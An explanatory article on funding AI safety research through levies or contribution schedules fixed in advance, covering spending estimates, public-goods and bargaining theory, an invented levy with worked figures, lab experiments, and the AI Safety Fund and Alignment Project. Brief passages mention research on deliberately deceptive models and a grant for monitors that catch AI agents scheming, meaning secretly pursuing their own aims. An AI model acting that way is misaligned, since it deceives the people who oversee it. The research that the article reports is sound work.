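# Funding AI safety research through developer contributions set in advance

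## Who pays for AI safety research, and what it means to fix contributions in advance

AI safety research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, testing them for dangerous abilities and limiting the harm they can cause. Much of it happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Philanthropists and governments pay for most of the rest. Each developer decides for itself how much to spend on its own safety teams, and typically decides case by case how much to give outside researchers.

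A developer could instead commit to a rule before anyone knows how large the payments will be. The rule may be a levy (a compulsory payment that a law imposes for a stated purpose) or a contribution schedule (an agreement that ties each company's payment to a measure such as revenue). Electricity companies in the United States and gambling companies in Britain have paid for research under such rules. No dedicated levy for AI safety research appears to be in operation as of late 2026, but there are voluntary funds, company pledges, proposals, and laws that charge developers for related purposes.

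### Current spending

Philanthropic giving is the easiest part of the funding to count. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grant-makers on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers eleven funders, whose contributions add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total.

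These figures are rough. The compiler calls many of them best guesses and warns that some money may be counted twice, first when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one passes it on. The $350 million expected from Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, is double a half-year figure. The $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a guess based on $130 million of announced grants and a plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes. The foundation's AI programme also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so part of that money will go to work that few would count as safety research. Coefficient's 2025 figure could be too low, because it omits any grants that Coefficient did not make public.

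Governments pay for safety research partly through their own institutes. The British institute develops tests for dangerous abilities and runs them on leading companies' models. The bulletin's totals exclude government funding, so they understate the money available outside companies by an unknown amount. The institutes' budgets would not show how much governments spend on safety research, because research is only part of what the institutes do.

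Developers publish little about their own safety spending. The best recent figure comes from Anthropic and measures compute, the computing power that a company uses to train, study and run its models. In one sample week of July 2026, about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was 12%. Anthropic regards both numbers as conservative because it classified work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. It also cautions, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports, that some safety research depends more on people than on machines, which a compute share does not capture. The figures cover only one week at one company, which classified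 the work itself. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the post that introduced its new measurements, Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

Converting the share into dollars takes some guesswork. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and its prospectus reported $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Revenue was $16.3 billion and the operating loss $693 million, which implies operating costs of about $17 billion. If the whole $8.95 billion had gone to research compute, 6% would be about $540 million for the half-year. Some of the computing served customers, so the true sum for safety compute must be lower, assuming the July week was typical.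 Safety researchers' salaries would be an additional expense.

The comparison with philanthropy holds despite this uncertainty. In six months, Anthropic alone spent about five times as much on computing and infrastructure as the bulletin's eleven funders expect to give in all of 2026. If it gave one percent of its operating costs to safety research, about $170 million for the half-year, it would be among the three or four largest outside funders in the field.

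### Which findings are public goods

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude others from using it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. They distinguish these from club goods, such as satellite networks, which many people can use at once but whose owners can exclude those who do not pay.

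Suppose a developer discovers a test that exposes models which behave well only when observed. Once it publishes the test, every rival can run it, and the resulting safer models protect many people who have never bought anything from the developer. The developer cannot charge those people, though it paid for the researchers and the compute and may have delayed a product to do the work. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that markets may supply too little safety, because a company bears the costs privately but captures only part of the benefit, and because each company can hope to benefit from what the others fund without paying for it (free riding).

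That argument fits some safety research much better than the rest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots far more useful, so companies have reason to pay for it without a levy. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assessed whether each type of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Research on making better use of human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers. Another 24% dealt with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, which helps a company recruit researchers and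 build better models.

At the other end, the authors found three areas with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: building small deceptive models to study deception, the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another, and designs that are safe by construction. Together these areas accounted for three of the 80 papers. The count is more than two years old and omits research the companies didn't publish, so it is poor evidence of what they neglect today. Anyone choosing projects for a common fund could still ask the three questions about incentives of each one.

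A finding that stays inside the company that made it is not a public good in the economists' sense, because the company can exclude everybody else from using it. There are good reasons for keeping some results private. Delaney and colleagues point out that research on resisting attacks can help attackers, and that work which makes a model safer may also make it more capable, so a company would rather not share that work with competitors. Even a published method protects the public only as far as other developers adopt it. Funding safety research therefore produces a public good only under certain conditions, most obviously that the results are published.

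### The parts of a contribution rule

An advance rule has to settle eight things. An invented agreement among AI developers shows them at work.

| Part | What it settles | Invented term |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Which companies the rule binds | Every signatory that trains general-purpose AI models |
| Trigger | The event that starts the duty to pay | Development spending of $1 billion or more in a calendar year |
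| Contribution base | The quantity from which the payment follows | All development spending in that year |
| Rate | The share of the base that is due | 1% |
| Floor and cap | The least and the most that a paying company owes | $15 million and $100 million a year |
| Duration | How long the rule runs and when the parties may reopen it | Ten years, with one review after five |
| Who spends | Who chooses the research | An independent foundation with no payers on its board |
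| Default | What follows when a company does not pay | Interest of 10% a year, and public notice after 60 days |

Let S be a company's development spending in millions of dollars. If S is below 1,000, the company owes nothing. Otherwise it owes min(100, max(15, 0.01 × S)) million dollars, which is one percent of its spending, with a minimum of $15 million and a maximum of $100 million. Four companies would pay as follows.

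| Company | Development spending | Payment | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.8 billion | nothing | 0% |
| B | $1.2 billion | $15 million (floor) | 1.25% |
| C | $6 billion | $60 million | 1% |
| D | $14 billion | $100 million (cap) | 0.71% |

The fund receives $175 million. Although the headline rate is 1%, the effective rate is highest for the smallest payer and lowest for the largest. At the trigger, one more dollar of spending costs a company $15 million. If all four companies double their spending, C also reaches the cap, and total payments rise by only 37%, to $240 million. In an industry growing this fast, a cap in fixed dollars can affect the fund's income more than the rate does.

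The contribution base gives payers the most room to reduce what they owe. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) concerns laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute, but a contribution base raises the same problem of what to count. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that put the direct development cost of its V3 model below $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, another model whose outputs had helped to train V3. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including abandoned training runs and data preparation, and would require an itemised report that outsiders can audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended excluding discarded branches of work, but Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers leave out substantial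 parts of the process. Their own definition of development excludes human labour, so a schedule that used it would charge nothing on researchers' salaries.

They also propose to exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, provided the developer can justify the exemption in its report. Under the invented schedule, each dollar of in-house safety work would then lower the payment by one cent, which is enough to avoid penalising the work but hardly enough to encourage it. Relabelling ordinary development as safety work would also save only one cent per dollar, except that a company close to the trigger could save the whole $15 million.

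A rule can also start with a known cost and divide it among payers in proportion to their size, which is called a pro rata assessment. If B, C and D had to cover a research budget of $200 million in proportion to their spending, they would owe about $11 million, $57 million and $132 million. The researchers know what they will receive, but each company's bill depends on the others. If D refused to pay and the rule shifted its share to the other two, C's bill would nearly triple, to $167 million. Under a fixed rate, C would still owe $60 million and the fund would lose D's contribution. The clause on default therefore determines who bears the risk that a company won't pay, as well as how that company is penalized.

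The case for keeping payers off the board that spends the money is clearest in model testing. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies have reason to prefer tests their models will pass, and that outside testers may provide easy tests if doing so wins them more business. A foundation whose income is set by a formula has less to fear from disappointing a payer, at least until the review in year five.

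### Common funds, in-house shares and regulators' fees

Companies and legislators can describe very different payments as money for AI safety. Under the invented schedule, companies pay into a common fund and somebody else picks the projects. Such a fund can support research that no single company has much reason to finance, and it can require publication. Its weakness is that a grant does not by itself give anyone the right to examine a developer's unreleased system. Delaney and colleagues observe that universities can still improve interpretability techniques without the largest models.

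A developer may instead promise to spend a fixed share of its own resources on safety. It keeps the money, chooses the projects and can keep the results to itself, but it gives up other uses of those resources. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so any extra compute for safety must come from one of the other two. Verifying such a promise requires checking how the company classifies its work. Anthropic's 6% would have been higher, without any additional research, if the company had counted as safety work the research that serves safety and capabilities equally.

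A fee for a regulator pays for supervision by staff who read developers' reports, investigate incidents and enforce the law. Pro rata assessment suits this kind of fee because the agency has a budget to cover. Supervision may make developers more careful without producing any new knowledge about how to make models safe, unless the law also gives the agency a research task. A body can also do research without regulating anyone, as the British institute does with its research on testing.

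The distinction matters most when one payment can offset another. Suppose the invented agreement let companies deduct in-house safety spending from what they owe. If company C spent 6% of its $6 billion on work it classed as safety research, it could claim a $360 million deduction against the $60 million it owed. C would then comply in full without paying anything into the common fund.

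## Why negotiated contributions stall, and whether an early rule avoids it

Developers that negotiate each contribution separately can end up paying nothing, agreeing on terms that favour whichever developer is in less of a hurry, or agreeing only after years of waiting for each other to give way. These failures have different causes, and a rule fixed in advance helps with some more than others. Economists and political scientists developed most of the theory with climate treaties, trade talks or arms control in mind, so parts of it fit a handful of AI companies badly.

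### Deadlock

Suppose four developers can each contribute up to $100 million to published safety research, and every dollar contributed is worth 40 cents to each of the four, including any that contribute nothing. Each dollar produces $1.60 of benefit for the group, a net gain of 60 cents. But the developer that contributes it gets back only 40 cents, so it loses 60 cents on each dollar whatever the others do. If all four care only about their own returns, none of them will contribute.

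| Developers giving $100 million | Gain of each giver | Gain of each non-giver | Gain of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| One | –$60 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| Two | –$20 million | $80 million | $120 million |
| Three | $20 million | $120 million | $180 million |
| Four | $60 million | – | $240 million |

The table leaves out the benefit to everyone else, so it understates the loss from the deadlock. If a government added more than $1.50 to each dollar given, giving would be profitable even for a developer acting alone.

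The developers could also sign a contract in which each promises to give if the others do. According to the Coase theorem, parties who can make enforceable agreements at no cost will bargain their way to an efficient outcome. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997; journal version 2000), Dixit and Olson object that parties to a voluntary agreement must first decide whether to take part in the bargaining. In their model, each party makes that decision alone, and those who take part then bargain without friction over what to provide.

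In the four-developer case, two participants would each lose $20 million by giving, so they would agree to give nothing. Three would each gain $20 million, so they would go ahead. If all four have joined, any one of them can therefore leave, let the other three pay, and raise its own gain from $60 million to $120 million. An agreement of three is stable because the outsider would lose by joining, and the project would end if a member left. But having nobody join is also stable, since a developer that joins alone changes nothing.

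A smaller benefit can make full cooperation easier. If each dollar returned 30 cents to each member instead of 40, three givers would lose $10 million each and four would gain $20 million each. The project would then collapse if any member left, so all four would have reason to stay. Dixit and Olson likewise find outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient in their public-goods model, but even very small bargaining costs eliminate the efficient outcome. They outline a form of coercion that restores efficiency, and a compulsory levy would supply roughly that.

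Without compelling anyone to join, the developers could agree that nothing takes effect until all four have signed. Staying out would then cost a developer its whole $60 million gain. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, study groups that set a minimum number of participants before anyone decides whether to join. The threat to abandon the agreement is hard to make believable, because once one developer has refused, the other three can still gain $20 million each by going ahead without it, and the developer that refused knows this.

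The three might go ahead and then try to bring in the fourth. *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (2022) points out that a partial agreement gives everyone a reason to renegotiate if the group would gain more with all members included. Here the fourth developer would lose $60 million by contributing, while the other three would gain $120 million between them. Everyone would be better off if the three paid it a sum between those two amounts to join. But the latecomer would end up with at least $120 million, and the three early signers with at most $40 million each. Every developer would therefore like to be the holdout, the party that refuses or delays agreement in order to pay less or get better terms.

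When Hong and Lim (2016) tested Dixit and Olson's game in the laboratory, groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, particularly when the groups were larger. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen model contract negotiations and find that every consistent equilibrium is efficient when there are two parties, but that in some situations with more than two parties and voluntary participation, every consistent equilibrium is inefficient. A deal between two leading developers should therefore be easier to reach than one among four, although it would cover less of the industry.

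Keeping the results private doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) find that even with club goods, some parties can profit by staying out while others pay for the good, then negotiating access to it. Similarly, a developer could decline to help found a members-only research programme, then offer to buy the results once it knew which projects had worked.

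This assumes that the developers know what the research is worth to one another. Suppose instead that four developers must decide together on a $400 million programme, at $100 million each. The programme is worth either $180 million or $60 million to each developer, with even odds, and only that developer knows which. It is worth its total cost if at least two of them value it at $180 million, which happens 11 times in 16. But they will all accept an equal split only if all four do, which happens once in 16. Charging more to the developers who value the programme more would make agreement possible in many of the remaining cases, but it would also give those developers a reason to say it is worth only $60 million to them.

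Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove that when everyone must consent and the parties' private valuations are independent of one another, the chance of reaching an efficient agreement falls towards zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that agreeing is efficient.

This result counts less against an agreement among frontier developers, because there are few of them and the proof concerns large groups. Their valuations of safety research are also unlikely to be independent, since a serious accident at one company would make the research more valuable to all. The result counts more against a scheme that needs the consent of hundreds of companies that build products on AI models. Even then, organisation can help. In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and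 Palfrey (2024) study groups that succeed only if a required fraction of members takes a costly step. They find that a well-designed organisation gives groups of limited size a substantial advantage over unorganised ones, even in cases where success becomes hopeless as the group grows very large.

### Bargaining advantage

Parties that expect to reach a deal still have to divide the gain from it. In the standard model, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns proposing how to split a sum, and each refusal delays any deal. A number between 0 and 1 measures each party's patience. If it is 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. The first proposer's patience is d1, and the other party's is d2.

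The second party accepts any offer that is worth at least as much as refusing and making the next proposal itself. Let a be the share that the first party keeps when it proposes, and b the share that the second party keeps when it proposes. Then 1 − a = d2·b, because the first party offers just enough to make the second accept, and 1 − b = d1·a for the same reason with the roles reversed. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

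a = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

If d1 is 0.9 and d2 is 0.8, the first proposer keeps about 71%. If both are 0.9, it keeps about 53%, slightly more than half because it goes first. If the less patient party proposes first, with d1 at 0.8 and d2 at 0.9, it keeps only about 36%.

In talks about safety funding, the impatient party might be a research group whose payroll money runs out in the spring, or a developer that wants an agreement before a vote on new regulation. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) calls a state more powerful on an issue if it loses less by going without an agreement. By this definition, the AI developer least concerned about safety has the most power, because it has the least to lose when talks fail. It can hold out for the smallest contribution even if its own models most need the research.

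The parties in Rubinstein's bargaining model nevertheless agree at once. Each can work out how the haggling would go, so the first proposal is one the other side accepts. Even if the split is unfair, research gets funded from the first day. Impatience can therefore explain how much each party pays, but not why talks drag on for years.

### Delay

One possible explanation is the war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give way. Waiting hurts both sides, but the one that gives way first leaves the better deal to the other. Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff applied the idea in 1984 to groups whose members wait for somebody else to supply a public good. The four developers could be in such a contest. Once three of them pay, each payer gains $20 million and the fourth gains $120 million, so a developer gains $100 million more by outlasting the rest.

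Fearon models two states that have two possible agreements before them. Both prefer either agreement to none, but each has a different favourite. The first state gets x a year from its favourite and y from the other, while the second gets 1 − x and 1 − y. Until they agree, they bear yearly costs of c1 and c2, and both discount the future at a yearly rate r. Fearon shows that if they do not settle immediately, the expected wait in years is

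(x − y) / (r × [1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)])

A bigger difference between the two deals lengthens the wait, and higher costs of having no deal shorten it. In the model's numerical example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10%. Compared with having no agreement, a state's favourite deal is worth 20% more than the other one. The expected wait is one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is about 63%. This wait is the worst case the model allows, since in other equilibria one side may give way at the start.

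Hidden information gives the parties a better reason to wait. In a second version of the model, each state knows how much it loses without an agreement but not how much the other loses. Any negotiator can claim to be in no hurry, but holding out is convincing because a party that needs the deal loses more by waiting. In Fearon's example, the winner gets 1 a year, the loser gets nothing, and each side loses between 1 and 2 for each year of delay. At a discount rate of 10%, a state that loses 2 a year gives way immediately. One that loses 1.5 would hold out for about four years, and one that loses 1.2 for about eleven, unless its opponent gave way sooner.

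The restriction to two possible deals matters because negotiators can usually split the difference. Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory makes no clear prediction when many deals are possible. Some models predict immediate agreement, while others predict long standoffs if the parties are unsure about each other. Developers arguing about money can choose any rate between 0.5% and 1%. Long standoffs seem more likely over questions that are harder to split, such as whether the companies or an independent board should choose the research, or whether the results must be public.

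### What an early rule changes

The simplest advantage of a common rule is that it leaves less to negotiate. *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) cites a 2014 proposal by the economist Martin Weitzman that climate negotiators should focus on a uniform carbon price. They would then negotiate one number for all countries instead of a separate emission limit for each.

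The same change would give each of the four developers a reason to ask for a higher contribution, even though it would have to pay more itself. When they negotiate four separate amounts, each wants a lower figure for itself and higher figures for the others. If they instead negotiate one amount that binds all of them, a developer that gets it reduced by a dollar saves that dollar but loses $1.60 in benefits, because the other three also give less.

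In practice, the parties to a levy would still have to choose what the rate applies to, and a company with high revenue but modest spending on compute would prefer a charge on compute. They could also reopen the question of who pays through floors, caps and exemptions. If developers used those clauses to get individual treatment, they would again be negotiating separate amounts, despite the nominally common rule.

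Deciding early also makes agreement easier. Suppose the four developers in the $400 million programme decide before any of them knows whether it will be worth $180 million or $60 million to them. Each expects a benefit of $120 million for its $100 million, so all four can sign, and the group gains $80 million on average. If they wait until each knows its own value, and still require everyone's consent to an equal split, the average gain is only $20 million because they rarely all agree. The drawback of agreeing early is that 5 times in 16 the group will pay for a programme worth less than $400 million. A perfectly informed planner would avoid those cases and achieve an average gain of $100 million.

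By late 2026, however, developers know quite a lot about how a rule would treat them. Anthropic can calculate that a 1% charge on its revenue would have cost it $163 million in the first half of the year. But nobody knows which companies will lead in ten years. A charge that applied only above a size no company had yet reached would preserve more of that uncertainty, but it would raise nothing until a company passed that size.

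An early rule can also protect money that somebody has already spent. Suppose an outside institute can build a testing facility for $100 million, and a developer values the finished facility at $150 million. The institute won't start for less than $100 million. Once it has spent $60 million on equipment that nobody else wants, it will finish for anything above the remaining $40 million. The developer can then reopen the negotiation and offer $45 million. Economists call this hold-up. An institute that expects it may never start, or may build something smaller that it could sell elsewhere. Fixing the payment beforehand solves the problem only if the developer can't get out of it later, and ensuring that is the main difficulty with early rules.

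### Why a lasting rule may be harder to agree

Fearon argues that states can find it harder to reach an agreement when they expect to deal with one another for a long time. If the terms will bind for decades, a small advantage in them is worth a great deal, and the parties will hold out longer to get it. Political scientists had generally argued that a long relationship makes cooperation easier, because each state can punish the other for cheating. Fearon accepts that this helps states keep an agreement once they have made it.

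In Fearon's example, the expected wait was one year at a discount rate of 10%. If the parties care more about the future and discount it at 5%, his formula gives an expected wait of two years, and at 1% it gives ten. Fearon also finds that when cooperation has a fixed end, the parties take longer to agree, on average, if the benefits will last longer.

In the previous section's invented example, Company C spent $6 billion a year on development, so lowering the levy rate from 1% to 0.8% would save it $12 million a year. That is the most it could gain by holding out in talks over a one-year deal. With a ten-year deal, it could save $120 million if its spending stayed level, while a month without an agreement would cost it the same as in the one-year talks. A rule meant to end yearly haggling may therefore just replace it with a single, longer dispute at the beginning.

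Fearon's evidence comes from diplomacy. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the main concessions came only in May 1967, when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let three such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to move on farm subsidies. Deadlines the negotiators set for themselves were largely useless. Fearon reads the early Cold War arms race the same way, because the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely. By contrast, states often agree quickly on short-lived matters such as joint action to steady a currency.

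These cases fit the theory but are a weak test of it. Fearon calls his assessment preliminary and says it is hard to measure how much governments discount the future. He also names other causes of slow talks, including complexity, scientific disagreement and the time it takes to build support at home. At least two of these would apply to AI safety, since nobody has settled which research reduces the risk most and a new levy would need a majority in a legislature.

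The case for an early rule can survive the objection if the parties are uncertain about who will benefit. In Fearon's formula, the wait is longer when the parties see a larger difference between the deals. If uncertainty about the future shrinks that difference from 1 to 0.1, with each party's cost of going without an agreement still at 5 and the discount rate at 10%, the expected wait falls from a year to about five weeks. But the parties may also see less harm in going without an agreement at an early stage, before an accident has frightened anyone. If the costs then fall from 5 to 0.5, the expected wait rises to about six months. The best time to negotiate would be after the developers have come to take the problem seriously and before they know whom the rule will favour, though such a time may not exist.

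A credible outside deadline could help. Congress unintentionally set one for the Kennedy Round, and a legislature could set one deliberately by passing a default levy that takes effect on a fixed date unless the companies agree on something better. The companies would presumably lobby over the default instead, but a legislature can decide by majority, so a single developer could not block the rule by refusing to sign.

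Fearon's argument also suggests some caution about agreements reached easily. Parties have little reason to bargain hard over terms they expect nobody to enforce, and he notes that states sometimes sign vague commitments for political purposes. If developers quickly agreed to a generous contribution schedule, it would be worth checking whether a company that didn't pay would face any penalty.

Any rule with an end date brings the bargaining problem back when it expires. Fearon observes that bargaining can start again when circumstances change or power shifts between the parties, and that some international agreements schedule such talks. By the time a contribution rule comes up for renewal, developers know who gained and who lost under it, so the uncertainty that made it easy to sign is gone. A party may also refuse to renew, as Meta did in Australia with its payments to news publishers.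 A shorter-term agreement is easier to reach but comes up for renewal sooner.

If the rule lapses before the parties agree to renew it, a developer that wants to pay less gains from delay, because it pays nothing while the talks continue. If the old rate stays in force until they agree on a new one, that developer has to keep paying, and delay favors whoever prefers the existing terms. Keeping the old rate in force protects the research budget better, but it also makes the original terms last longer, so by Fearon's logic the parties would bargain harder over them at the start.

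### Laboratory tests

Schmidt and Ockenfels tested whether people contribute more when they negotiate a single number. Players in groups of four could invest points in a common project. Each point invested returned 0.4 points each to two players, 0.6 to the third and 0.8 to the fourth, up to a limit. As in the four-developer example, each player always did best by investing nothing, but everyone did better if all invested. The players also started with different amounts of money.

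Before investing, players chose whether to join a negotiation, and those who joined had three minutes to exchange proposals. The experiment compared three formats. In the first, each participant committed only itself, much as countries do under the Paris climate agreement. In the second, participants had to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each of them, much like what negotiators attempted for the Kyoto Protocol. In the third, each participant proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal became binding on all who had joined.

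In the study, held in Munich in 2018, 500 people played five rounds in anonymous groups that changed each round. The table gives average investment as a percentage of the amount that would have been best for the group.

| Version of the experiment | Individual commitments | Separate amounts, agreed unanimously | One common minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal players, commitments enforced | 45% | 48% | 83% |
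| Unequal players, commitments not enforced | 34% | 34% | 52% |
| Identical players, commitments enforced | 41% | 58% | 57% |

With enforcement, nearly as many players joined negotiations over a common minimum (82%) as over individual commitments (83%) or separate amounts (88%). Enforcement also raised investment most under the common minimum, by 31 percentage points, compared with 11 and 14 in the other formats. Even without enforcement, the common minimum produced more investment than either alternative did with enforcement.

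Groups that negotiated separate amounts reached an agreement only 43% of the time, but when they did, they committed on average to 87% of the best amount. So the format failed mostly because people couldn't agree on a list of amounts. The common minimum could not fail this way, because disagreement just led to a lower minimum. Part of its advantage came from this fallback and might disappear in a negotiation where disagreement left the parties with nothing.

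When the players were identical, equal shares were the obvious answer, and negotiating separate amounts worked as well as negotiating one common amount. A common amount helped when the players differed and had no obvious way to divide the burden. Frontier developers differ a great deal in revenue, spending and attitude to risk, so the results for unequal players are more relevant to them.

The experiment supports negotiating one number, but it offers little evidence about doing so early. The players knew their own payoffs before they began, and no agreement lasted more than one round. Fearon's objection therefore remains untested, especially since the researchers imposed the format and the players didn't have to bargain over whether to adopt it. The common minimum was also the same amount for everyone, whereas a levy would normally be the same percentage. Schmidt and Ockenfels think a proportional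 rule may suit contributions to a fund better, but they leave that to later research. They also warn that their results may not carry over to real negotiations, where the number of parties could change how well each format works.

Outside the laboratory, letting the lowest proposal bind everyone means one reluctant developer could set everyone's rate at zero. For climate policy, Schmidt and Ockenfels favour the economist William Nordhaus's proposal to start with a club of major economies and bring in others later through trade penalties and financial help. A club of AI developers would need something comparable to offer or withhold, such as access to shared research or a place on a government's list of approved suppliers.

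An earlier experiment suggests that how parties set a minimum contribution matters as much as its level. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, let players form coalitions under different rules. Few players joined when the rule required members to contribute what was best for the coalition as a whole. Asking for less did not attract more members, although theory predicted it would. When each member could propose a minimum and the lowest proposal bound them all, more players joined and members contributed more. A rate developers help set might therefore attract more of them than a lower rate set by someone else, at least while joining is voluntary.

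Committing early without the others is riskier. In *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, players represented countries with high or low emissions, and some could make deals among themselves before the full negotiation. Committing early in this way did not necessarily promote cooperation, and the side deals widened the gap between what high and low emitters demanded. Early, unconditional cuts by high emitters were important for reaching the common target efficiently, but there was some evidence that low emitters responded by doing less. If developers behaved similarly, a large company that pledged a fixed sum before its rivals had agreed to anything could lead them to offer less. It could reduce that risk by making part of its pledge conditional on theirs.

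## Pooled funds filled by voluntary gifts: the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project

Frontier developers have voluntarily pooled money for outside safety research at least twice. Four of them announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with a little over $10 million. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests leading models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 and had raised more than £27 million for it by February 2026. In both cases the donors left the choice of research largely to others and did not commit to giving again.

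### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association. Four philanthropic donors joined them: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In the joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the companies gave a single total for all eight donors, so outsiders can't tell what any company paid, or even whether the companies paid more than the philanthropists. The total included money that the Packard Foundation intended to give but had not formally committed. The companies expected further contributions from other partners.

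They also presented the fund as a way to keep a pledge they had made at the White House that year to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. The fund would pay outsiders to develop the necessary tests.

The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. It invited the first grantees instead of holding an open competition, and began awarding their grants in April 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The grants were for developing new ways to evaluate models. The fund would pay only for research on model versions that developers had already deployed.

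The fund then opened calls for proposals in late 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. In June 2025, before the results were announced, Meridian said it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum began managing the fund itself. In December 2025, the Forum reported in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, had received more than $5 million in total, an average of over $450,000 each.

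Some of this money went to areas where the companies had done little research themselves. Delaney and colleagues had found that developers published very little on risks from interactions between AI systems. Two of the 11 grants address these risks: a University of Toronto study of how sanctions might regulate groups of AI systems, and a project on overseeing networks of agents at the Institute for Decentralized AI. Another grantee, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, meaning they secretly pursue their own aims. These two or three projects out of 11 are modest evidence that the fund supports research the companies neglect, as a common fund is supposed to.

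There is no public sign that anyone has refilled the fund. In August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still described a "$10 million+" initiative that had made two rounds of grants. The Forum credited its founding members and the philanthropies, but not Amazon or Meta, which joined later. It planned to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks. If the fund raised exactly $10 million and the second round cost exactly $5 million, the other $5 million had to cover the first round, administration and all later spending.

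$10 million would have covered about two and a half hours of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched its programme with over £15 million. The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and two British public research funders. Amazon Web Services also provided computing resources, which matter to academics who could not otherwise afford large experiments.

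In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government department and several smaller funders joined the Alignment Project, adding £12 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which was nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. In its press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the British government stated how much OpenAI gave but mentioned only "additional support" from Microsoft and others.

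The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the £27 million total averages £450,000 per project. Researchers had applied by September 2025, when the fund was £15 million, enough for about 33 projects at that average. Nearly half of the funded projects therefore depended on gifts that the institute announced five months after the deadline.

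A practical advantage of pooling is that a late donor can use a selection process that others have built. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company's gift would fund more of the proposals that experts had already vetted, without a new selection process. The gift made the programme bigger, whereas the theory of voluntary participation suggests that a latecomer will try to benefit while others pay. Still, nobody can know whether OpenAI would have given more, or sooner, under a different arrangement.

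In February the UK AI Security Institute promised to open applications for the next round in the summer, but the round did not open on schedule. By August 2026 the institute had closed applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants, according to its page *The Alignment Project*. It gave no reason there. The fund may have run out of money, because by the institute's own account the first round had awarded over £27 million, all the money it had raised. A second round would then have needed new gifts.

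### Which companies paid

The funds' published lists of backers differ. A dash means that the company is not on that fund's list, which doesn't prove that it gave nothing.

| Company | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founding donor, sum unpublished | Backer from the launch, sum unpublished |
| OpenAI | Founding donor, sum unpublished | £5.6 million in February 2026 |
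| Microsoft | Founding donor, sum unpublished | Joined in February 2026, sum unpublished |
| Google | Founding donor, sum unpublished | – |
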